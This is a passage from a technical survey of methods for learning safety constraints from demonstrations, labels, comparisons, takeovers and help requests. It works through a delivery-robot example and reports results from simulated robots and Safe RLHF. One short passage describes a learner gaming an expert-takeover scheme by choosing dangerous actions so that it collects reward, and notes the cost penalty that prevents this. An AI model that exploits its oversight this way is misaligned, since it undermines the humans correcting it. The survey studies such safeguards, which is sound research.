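Suppose the expert is optimal and both networks are exact, with $\hat V$ giving the best permitted return from each state. Any altered version that beats the expert must then break the constraint at some step. Otherwise, the robot could follow it for 24 steps, continue in the best permitted way, and earn more than the best permitted trajectory, which is impossible.

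For the delivery robot, the dynamics network might predict that turning towards A leads to a delivery in 4 steps. This imagined trip earns 6, more than the employee's trip, so the constraint network learns to forbid A without the robot having to drive there. But all the dynamics network's training data come from the corridor, so its prediction of where the turn leads is a guess. If it predicts a wall, no imagined trip beats the employee's, and the constraint network doesn't learn to forbid A.

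The noise makes such guesses common. The simulated robots accept commands between −1 and 1, and the noise has a standard deviation of 2, so more than 60% of the altered commands end up at −1 or 1. The predictions can therefore move far from anything the expert did.

Zhang and colleagues checked whether the imagined trajectories were really unsafe by applying the hidden constraint to them. For each of the five robots, between 92% and 100% of the selected trajectories contained a violation. For the half-cheetah, the share of selected trajectories that broke the position limit rose from zero on the first step to 83% on the last. This check used states predicted by the dynamics network, so it doesn't show that the real simulator would have produced those states.

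An imperfect expert is a more serious problem. If a driver steers slightly jerkily, a smoother version of her path earns more reward, and the method treats that smoother path as forbidden. The experts in the maze tests were planning programs, which have fewer such faults than people. A designer working with human recordings could treat an imagined trajectory as forbidden only if its return beats the expert's by some margin, as Chou and colleagues do, but would then miss rules that lower the return only a little.

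### Mazes and simulated robots

The first tests of the full method used four flat mazes with unsafe regions of different shapes. Counterfactual KKT received about 30,000 safe expert transitions per maze. ICSDICE received the same transitions plus 7,000 others that could include violations. The overlap between the learned and true unsafe regions (intersection divided by union) averaged 0.71 for Counterfactual KKT and 0.43 for ICSDICE. Zhang and colleagues marked the top 15% of each method's scores as unsafe, so the overlap shows how well each method locates the unsafe region, not whether it gets the size right.

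They then planned routes through the mazes with each learned constraint. The robot spent 4% to 9% of its steps in the true unsafe region with Counterfactual KKT, compared with 14% to 21% with ICSDICE. Even when the route was planned with the true unsafe region, the robot spent up to 6% of its steps there because it cut corners.

For the five robots, each constraint filtered the data for training a policy. The expert dataset had about 50,000 transitions. The table shows the average number of violating steps in an evaluation episode of 1,000 steps, over ten training runs:

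| Robot | Hidden limit | ICSDICE | Counterfactual KKT | Same, with a learned reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ant | Forward speed | 87.5 | 2.8 | 7.1 |
| Ant | Speed of four joints | 82.3 | 15.3 | 89.4 |
| Hopper | Angle of the foot | 110.6 | 17.6 | 65.1 |
| Half-cheetah | Position | 83.0 | 54.3 | 133.5 |
| Walker | Forward speed | 170.1 | 74.3 | 138.0 |

Counterfactual KKT had fewer violations than ICSDICE on every robot. Its reward was higher on the ant with limited joints and on the hopper, but lower on the other three. A method that only imitates the data had half as many violations on the walker, but a much lower return.

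Zhang and colleagues learned the constraints without the 200,000 possibly unsafe transitions, but they filtered those transitions and used them to train the final policies behind these results. They did this to match the way earlier work evaluated ICSDICE. A company with only safe recordings would have to train its robot another way, such as with the planning used in the mazes.

When the designer had no formula for the reward and trained a network to predict it, violations were two to six times as high (last column of the table), and on two robots they exceeded those of ICSDICE. The KKT conditions depend on how the reward changes with small changes in the state and action, and a network can predict rewards accurately while getting these slopes wrong. Training the network to match the true slopes reduced violations on all five robots, but a designer who knows the true slopes has little need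 to learn the reward.

The method needed both of its parts. When Zhang and colleagues trained the constraint network only on imagined trajectories, it rejected every transition in the second dataset, and the robots earned very little reward. When they trained it only on the KKT conditions, it accepted too many transitions on four of the five robots, and on four it ranked unsafe states above safe ones about half the time. With both, its acceptance rate differed from the correct rate by an average of 12 percentage points, compared with 53 for the imagined trajectories alone and 23 for the KKT conditions alone.

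On the hopper and the ant with limited joints, the full method still ranked a random pair of safe and unsafe states correctly only about 60% of the time. Yet its violations on both robots were more than 80% lower than ICSDICE's. Part of that reduction may come from discarding data unlike the expert's, whether or not it was unsafe.

### A cautious value function

Papadopoulos and Vouros skip the constraint altogether. Their algorithm, SafeQIL, builds caution into the value of each action instead. A classifier estimates the probability $\varphi(s)$ that a state comes from the demonstrations, and the learner in effect receives the reward

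$$R(s,a)=\varphi(s)\,r(s,a)+\big(1-\varphi(s)\big)\log\varphi(s)$$

If the task reward is 1, the learner receives 0.89 in a state with $\varphi=0.9$ and −1.97 in a state with $\varphi=0.1$. Since values include future rewards, an action that leads back to familiar states has a higher value than one that leads further from them. The learner can therefore recover after a bad step.

The second safeguard is a cap on the values of unfamiliar states. For each one, SafeQIL finds a similar state in the demonstrations and penalises any value above that of the expert's action there. (The printed formula picks the *least* similar state, presumably by mistake.) At the junction, the delivery robot would otherwise value the turn to A at 6. The cap lowers this to about 4, the value of B, and the penalty for unfamiliar states lowers it further. The same happens to route D, even if its surface is harmless.

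SafeQIL needs no recordings of unsafe behaviour, but it does not avoid unsafe trials during training. It learns from the robot's own runs as well as the demonstrations, so the robot must enter unfamiliar states before SafeQIL can learn accurate values for them.

The tests used four simulated tasks from a collection called Safety-Gymnasium. People controlled the robots with a keyboard and recorded 40 demonstrations per task, all without a violation. The table shows average reward and then average cost, over three training runs:

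| Task | People | No constraint | SafeQIL | Bayesian constraint inference | Imitation only |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reach a goal | 11.4 / 0 | 27.5 / 49 | 5.3 / 34 | 21.9 / 63 | 7.2 / 45 |
| Move in a circle | 24.3 / 0 | 58.8 / 392 | 27.1 / 29 | 26.3 / 5 | 11.9 / 34 |
| Press a button | 14.1 / 0 | 19.5 / 299 | −3.8 / 70 | −14.1 / 35 | 0.1 / 98 |
| Push an object | 7.5 / 0 | 1.5 / 245 | −0.6 / 57 | −9.1 / 56 | 0.8 / 88 |

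SafeQIL reduced the cost on all four tasks, by 30% to 93%. On the circle task, however, the Bayesian method from the 2022 benchmark earned almost the same reward at a fifth of the cost. The Bayesian method also had a lower cost on the button task, but it earned a much lower reward. On the pushing task, imitation had the best balance of reward and cost by Papadopoulos and Vouros's own measure.

The people had no violations on any task, and no method came close to that. SafeQIL got a higher reward than they did only on the circle task, and its reward was negative on two others. Its cost on the button task varied widely, with a mean of 70 and a standard deviation of 73.

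The evidence for the cap is weak too. On the goal task, removing it lowered the average cost from 34 to 29 and the reward from 5.3 to 4.3. Papadopoulos and Vouros keep the cap because the cost varied much more between runs without it, but three runs are too few to measure that variation well.

### What each method needs

The methods differ in what the designer must supply for the inference itself:

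| Method | Reward | Dynamics | New trials | Possibly unsafe recordings | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chou and colleagues (shorter trajectories) | Known | Known | None | None | List of unsafe states |
| Anwar and colleagues (standard loop) | Known | Not needed | Many, usually in a simulator | None | Constraint network |
| Lindner and colleagues (convex hull) | Not needed | Not needed | None | None | Limits on known features |
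| Quan and colleagues (ICSDICE) | Recorded with the data | Not needed | None | Yes | Constraint network |
| Zhang and colleagues (Counterfactual KKT) | Known formula | Learned from demonstrations | None | None | Constraint network |
| Papadopoulos and Vouros (SafeQIL) | Observed at each step | Not needed | Many | None | Policy only |

The delivery company has a map of the building, so it can sample shorter routes and find that A is suspicious without sending the robot there. Counterfactual KKT is more useful for machines whose movements nobody can describe with a simple formula, such as a walking robot. If the company has no reward function, the convex hull is the only option in the table, and somebody has to specify the features that matter.

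Zhang and colleagues tested their method only in simulation. Papadopoulos and Vouros did too, although their demonstrations came from people. Other researchers have inferred constraints from real behaviour. For example, Scobee and Sastry recorded volunteers, and Gaurav and colleagues studied motorway driving. Such recordings can show whether an inferred constraint fits what people do, but not whether a machine that obeys it would be safe.

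The settings would be harder to choose on a real machine. Zhang and colleagues used different amounts of noise for the mazes and the robots, and different targets for how strongly the network should mark imagined trajectories as forbidden. They list the need to adjust the method to each environment as a limitation. In simulation, the designer can check the settings against a hidden rule, but on a real machine they would have only safe recordings, which can't reveal a constraint that is too loose.

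## Adding bad examples, comparisons and interventions

Recordings of safe trips alone don't show whether an expert considers an untried option forbidden, merely dislikes it, or has never come across it. The expert can provide more information without stating a rule by labeling a trip as bad, choosing the better of two trips, taking over the controls, or answering when the robot asks for help.

### Labelling bad recordings

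Bad examples often exist already. *SafeDICE* (Jang, Kim and colleagues, 2023) mentions recordings from cars that crashed and toxic replies that chatbot users reported. Its algorithm needs a few recordings labelled as bad and a large unlabelled set that mixes good and bad behaviour, but no reward function.

Let $\rho_U$, $\rho_N$ and $\rho_P$ be the shares of time that the unlabelled, bad and good demonstrators spend on each state-action pair. If an unknown fraction $\alpha$ of the unlabelled data is bad, then

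$$\rho_U=(1-\alpha)\rho_P+\alpha\rho_N,\qquad\text{so}\qquad \rho_P=\frac{\rho_U-\alpha\rho_N}{1-\alpha}$$

SafeDICE subtracts the bad behaviour and imitates what is left. It sets $\alpha$ to the smallest value of $\rho_U/\rho_N$ over all pairs, which is the most it can subtract before some share becomes negative.

Suppose the unlabelled data is the 1,000 delivery trips that include the trainee's 50 along route A, and the employee labels ten other trips along A as bad. By trip count, A makes up 5% of the unlabelled data and 100% of the bad data, so $\alpha=0.05$. The subtraction removes A completely and leaves only B. SPIBB learned from the same 1,000 trips to take A every time.

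The estimate is accurate if good demonstrators almost never do something that bad ones do often. If careful drivers also took A on 2% of their trips, SafeDICE would remove those trips too, for an error of 2%. (The published bound is slightly too small because the proof loses a minus sign, but the difference is negligible for small errors.)

Jang and colleagues trained programs to act as the good and bad demonstrators. The table shows how often the learned policies broke the cost limit on three simulated tasks. The last column is for an algorithm that received the true reward and cost of every step:

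| Task | Labelled bad | Unlabelled | Imitating all unlabelled data | SafeDICE | True costs known |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cart-pole | 80 | 5,000 | 48% | 34% | 6% |
| Walker | 10 | 2,000 | 22% | 0% | 1% |
| Quadruped | 50 | 2,000 | 38% | 24% | 16% |

On the walker, ten labels were as useful as knowing every cost. On cart-pole, some starting positions make a violation unavoidable, but the last column shows that SafeDICE could have avoided most of its violations.

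The method can remove only the kinds of bad behaviour that someone has labelled. If another 2% of the unlabelled trips go down a flight of stairs and nobody labels an example, subtracting A raises their share to 2.1%. *DexDICE* (2026) found this weakness in a larger test, where SafeDICE broke the cost limit on 20 of 38 tasks because its bad examples did not cover enough of the unsafe behaviour. Three methods that used the true costs met the limit on 30 to 35 tasks, but with noticeably lower returns.

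SafeDICE also assumes two distinct types of demonstrator. On the walker, the good demonstrator's average cost was 56 and the bad one's was 378. People's behaviour probably varies more gradually, and *OSIL* (2026) is designed for unlabelled recordings with a range of costs.

Hoang, Mai and Varakantham (2023), in *Imitate the Good and Avoid the Bad*, label the learner's own attempts. Their algorithm, SIM, repeatedly runs the current policy and labels a trajectory good if it earns enough reward within the cost limit, and bad if it exceeds the limit or earns too little. It then updates the policy to behave more like the good trajectories and less like the bad ones.

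SIM provably doesn't need a cost function if someone can identify every trajectory that breaks the constraint. A policy satisfies the constraint if it never produces those trajectories and keeps the others in the same proportions as the starting policy. But such a policy may not exist, because a good decision can still lead to a bad trajectory by chance.

On six simulated navigation tasks, SIM earned the highest reward of the methods that stayed within the cost limit. Versions that learned from only good or only bad trajectories did worse. But the labels in these tests came from a known cost function. Without one, a person would have to judge new trajectories throughout training, and the learner would have to produce bad ones. Hoang and colleagues started with a policy trained to a looser cost limit, 28 instead of 18, partly to generate more unsafe examples.

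### Comparing and ranking trips

A demonstration shows only the expert's favourite option, while comparisons can also rank the options she rejects. With the corridor closed, the employee would prefer A to C if she merely disliked wet steps, and C to A if she had a rule against them. Because she never takes A or C, watching her take B any number of times cannot distinguish these explanations, but asking her to compare A and C once can.

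*Bayesian Constraint Inference from User Demonstrations Based on Margin-Respecting Preference Models* (Papadimitriou and Brown, 2024) reduces the expert's work by asking them to sort demonstrations into ranked groups, such as good, bad and very bad. The method treats every demonstration in a better group as preferable to every one in a worse group, so sorting 180 demonstrations into three groups of 60 produces 10,800 comparisons.

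The designer knows the ordinary reward, and the algorithm infers which features carry a penalty and how large it is. It assumes that the expert prefers trajectory $i$ to trajectory $j$ with probability

$$P(i\succ j)=\frac{e^{R_i-m}}{e^{R_i-m}+e^{R_j}}$$

where $R$ is the average reward per step, including penalties, multiplied by a constant. The margin $m$ is larger for groups that are further apart in quality. Without it, the model treats "slightly worse" and "much worse" in the same way. The expert states roughly how the gaps compare, for example that the gap between bad and very bad is four times the gap between good and bad. The algorithm then tunes the margins to match.

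Averaging over steps can distort the penalties when trips differ in length. Preferring B to A implies a penalty of at least 2 points for a wet step if trips are compared by total return, but at least 3.3 if they are compared by average return per step, because A's shorter length makes it look better.

Papadimitriou and Brown tested the method on two simulated robots with a hidden limit on how far forward they could go. They gave it 100 good and 100 bad demonstrations for each robot. They gave the comparison method, by Gaurav and colleagues, 200 nominally good demonstrations, some of which broke the limit.

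| Robot | True limit | Squared error, ranked groups | Squared error, Gaurav and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Half-cheetah | 8 | 0.07 | 69.7 |
| Ant | 10 | 0.20 | 103.4 |

The older method placed both limits near the robots' starting positions. The ranking method was also six to seven times faster, because it tests a proposed penalty directly against the comparisons instead of training a new policy each time. But it had labels that the older method lacked, which may explain much of its advantage. The demonstrations came from trained programs, and the experiments assumed that the expert would report the gaps between groups correctly.

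### Separating "better" from "acceptable"

A comparison shows which of two trips is worse, but not whether either is acceptable. *Safe RLHF* (Dai, Pan and colleagues, 2023) addresses this problem for a language model trained by reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Paid workers first label each response as safe or unsafe, checking it against 14 categories of harm. They then compare pairs of responses twice, once for helpfulness and once for harmlessness.

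A reward model learns from the helpfulness comparisons. A separate cost model $C$ learns from the harmlessness comparisons and the safety labels by minimising

$$-\log\sigma\big(C(y_w)-C(y_l)\big)-\log\sigma\big(s_w C(y_w)\big)-\log\sigma\big(s_l C(y_l)\big)$$

averaged over the pairs. Here $y_w$ is the more harmful response, $s$ is +1 for an unsafe response and −1 for a safe one, and $\sigma(x)=1/(1+e^{-x})$. The first term ranks the two responses. The other two terms push unsafe responses above zero and safe ones below, which gives the cost a meaningful threshold. Training then maximises the reward while a Lagrange multiplier keeps the average cost under that threshold.

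Dai and colleagues ran three rounds of this method on Alpaca-7B, a small open model. From the second round, they also searched for prompts that still produced harmful answers and added them to the data. On the evaluation prompts, the share of responses that workers judged harmful fell from 53.1% to 2.45%. Human judges also rated the final model as more helpful than the original. None of seven fixed penalty weights balanced helpfulness and harmlessness as well as this method did.

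The constraint is still soft. The learned cost can be negative, so limiting the average to zero does not guarantee zero harm. For example, nine responses with a cost of −1 and one with a cost of 9 average zero.

*Certifiable Safe RLHF* (2025) objects that comparisons force the cost model to rate one of two harmless answers as worse. Its own cost model instead learns from a label for each response. In one example, it gives a safe response a score of 0.05, while the Safe RLHF model gives the same response 0.80 and classifies it as unsafe. The objection is only partly right, because Safe RLHF's safety labels allow both answers to have costs below zero. Individual examples also don't show how often the error happens.

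Other successors change the constraint or the training method. According to *Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation* (2026), HC-RLHF replaces the limit on average cost with a guarantee that holds with high confidence, and SafeDPO replaces reinforcement learning with supervised learning. The method proposed in that paper leaves the model unchanged and balances reward against cost while the model generates text. *Safe RLHF-V* (2025) trains separate reward and cost models for systems that also process images.

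Safe RLHF evaluates responses to single prompts, and Dai and colleagues leave longer conversations to future work. So the fall to 2.45% doesn't show how a language-model agent would behave if it could edit files or send messages over many steps. Each step might look harmless to a worker who sees only that step.

### Taking over the controls

In *Safe Driving via Expert Guided Policy Optimization*, Peng, Li and colleagues (2021) train a reinforcement learner with an expert who takes over when necessary, like a driving instructor with a student. A guardian checks every action the learner proposes. If the expert would choose that action with a probability of at least $\eta$, the car carries it out. Otherwise, the expert drives.

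The learner uses both kinds of experience. In the states where the expert took over, training raises the estimated value of the expert's actions and lowers that of the learner's own.

The learner can exploit this by always choosing dangerous actions, so that the expert does all the driving and earns it a high reward. Peng and colleagues prevent this by assigning each takeover a cost of 1 and limiting the expected number of takeovers per episode. The expert's takeovers define the cost function, so she doesn't have to write one.

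They also bound the risk during training. If the expert's own action is unsafe with probability at most $\epsilon$ at each step, the expected discounted number of unsafe steps is at most

$$\frac{\epsilon}{1-\gamma}\Big(1+\frac{1}{\eta}+\frac{\gamma}{1-\gamma}K\Big)$$

where $K$ is the size of the largest set of actions the guardian allows. With $\gamma=0.99$, $\eta=0.1$ and $K=1$, the bound is $11{,}000\,\epsilon$, compared with $100\,\epsilon$ if the expert drives all the time. Keeping it below 0.01 requires an expert who makes an unsafe choice less than once in a million steps.

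Peng and colleagues tested the method in a driving simulator with traffic, cones and warning triangles. They report that it drove more safely than the comparison methods, both during and after training, and learned faster. The guardian needs the expert's probability for every action, which a person can't supply, so a program has to act as the expert. *TakeAD* (2025) also replaces the human driver with a program, which takes over for two seconds when it predicts a collision.

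The guardian measures how unusual an action is for the expert, not how dangerous it is. For the delivery robot, it would block A, C and D, because the employee takes none of them. If she watched the robot, she could stop it at the wet floor and let it continue along C, which would show that C is merely slow.

### Asking before acting

Someone has to watch every trip to know when to take over. In 2021, Michael Cohen, Marcus Hutter and Neel Nanda proposed an imitation learner that instead asks for help when it is uncertain. It follows the pessimistic rule described earlier, taking each action with the lowest probability that any plausible model of the demonstrator assigns to it. It asks for help with the remaining probability.

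Suppose two models give "straight on" probabilities of 0.98 and 0.94 at a familiar junction, and "turn" probabilities of 0.02 and 0.06. The lower values for each action, 0.94 and 0.02, add up to 0.96, which leaves a 4% chance of asking. At the turn to route D, where the models disagree completely, the robot always asks.

The demonstrator answers by choosing the action herself, and the learner then gives less weight to the models that predicted a different action. Cohen, Hutter and Nanda prove that requests become rare and that the learner is unlikely to cause events that would be sufficiently unlikely if the demonstrator always acted. The proof assumes that one of the candidate models is correct. If every model leaves out the type of floor, the models may make the same prediction about D, in which case the robot will not ask the demonstrator.

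### One answer about route D

The robot's designer could use any of these signals to learn about the new surface. The table assumes that the employee judges trips by their total return and answers consistently:

| Signal | The employee's answer | What it settles | What remains open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Label | A recorded trip along D is bad | The robot should not repeat that trip | Which of the five steps was wrong |
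| Comparison | D is better than B | The surface loses at most 1 point | Whether she has overlooked a danger |
| Comparison | B is better than D | The surface loses at least 1 point | Whether she has a rule or a dislike |
| Takeover | She stops the robot at the edge of the surface | Driving onto it is unacceptable to her | Whether similar surfaces are also unacceptable |
| Request for help | She steers the robot along D | She doesn't always take the corridor | Whether D is still acceptable in wet weather |

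If she prefers B to D, a separate label of "acceptable" or "unacceptable" for D shows whether she considers D unsafe or only worse than B. Dai and colleagues separate preference from safety in the same way.

The signals also differ in when the risk occurs. The employee can label a trip along D only after someone has made it. She can compare two routes on a map before the robot moves, and she can answer a question while it waits at the junction. A takeover works only if she reacts in time.

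### Effort and disagreement

In *SafeMIL*, Burnwal, Bhatt and Ravindran point out that people may find it difficult to score the risk of each step accurately, but can often collect whole trajectories that contain risky behaviour. The learner then has to work out which part of each trajectory was risky.

Larger systems need many more judgements. In Safe RLHF, each prompt had three to six responses, giving 3 to 15 pairs to compare. Dai and colleagues describe the financial cost as substantial. Requests for help save effort but may come too late. For example, a car at 10 metres per second travels 20 metres while its driver takes two seconds to answer.

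People also disagree about these judgements. In Safe RLHF, workers agreed on 66.5% of safety judgements and 69.0% of helpfulness judgements, but only 61.7% when a single judgement had to cover both. If each safety comparison has a right answer and workers make mistakes independently, 66.5% agreement means that each worker is right about 79% of the time. A majority vote of three would be right about 88% of the time, but it takes three times the work and doesn't help if the workers disagree about what counts as harm.

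The effect of a wrong label depends on the method. If one of the ten trips the employee labels as bad actually followed B, SafeDICE still removes A completely, because the unlabelled data contain many trips along B. A rare detail can do more damage. Suppose the robot also stopped at a bench on one of the ten bad trips, and did so on only one of the 1,000 unlabelled trips. The smallest ratio is then $0.001/0.1=0.01$, so SafeDICE subtracts too little and leaves A on about 4% of trips. In practice, the classifier that estimates these ratios may smooth out some of this noise.

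When demonstrations are ranked in groups, one sorting error creates many false comparisons. If the expert puts one of 60 "bad" demonstrations in the "good" group, the algorithm receives 59 false comparisons, one with each demonstration left in the "bad" group, and treats them as independent evidence.

### When the harm comes later

An expert can judge only what she can see or foresee. In the braking example, the crash is already unavoidable when the car is 8 metres from the wall, but a recording that ends there shows no collision.

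Pham, De Magistris and colleagues (2018), in *Constrained Exploration and Recovery from Experience Shaping*, label an action as negative if it makes failure unavoidable, even if the failure comes later. An action is positive if the agent can still recover, and uncertain if it is not known whether the agent can recover. A neural network learns limits on the actions allowed in each state, so that positive actions meet every limit and negative ones break at least one. A separate reinforcement learning process classifies the uncertain actions. On simulated collision-avoidance tasks, agents with these limits earned higher rewards after fewer rounds of training.

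Takeovers can also come too late. *RoG-DAgger* (2026) examined the moments just before an expert program took over a simulated car. In about 30% of them, following the expert's plan still led towards a collision. The program evaluated too few manoeuvres, took over at the wrong time, or relied on information the learner couldn't see. A learner that copies such a plan learns a response that doesn't prevent the crash. But taking over much earlier gives the learner less experience of the situations its own mistakes create.

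Some harms appear long after the trip. If water slowly rusts the robot's wheel bearings, the employee may label a wet trip as acceptable and have no reason to take over. When a bearing fails months later, the company can go back and label that robot's recorded trips as bad. Many of those trips will have been harmless, but SafeDICE can tolerate that if wet floors are much more common in them than in the rest of the data.
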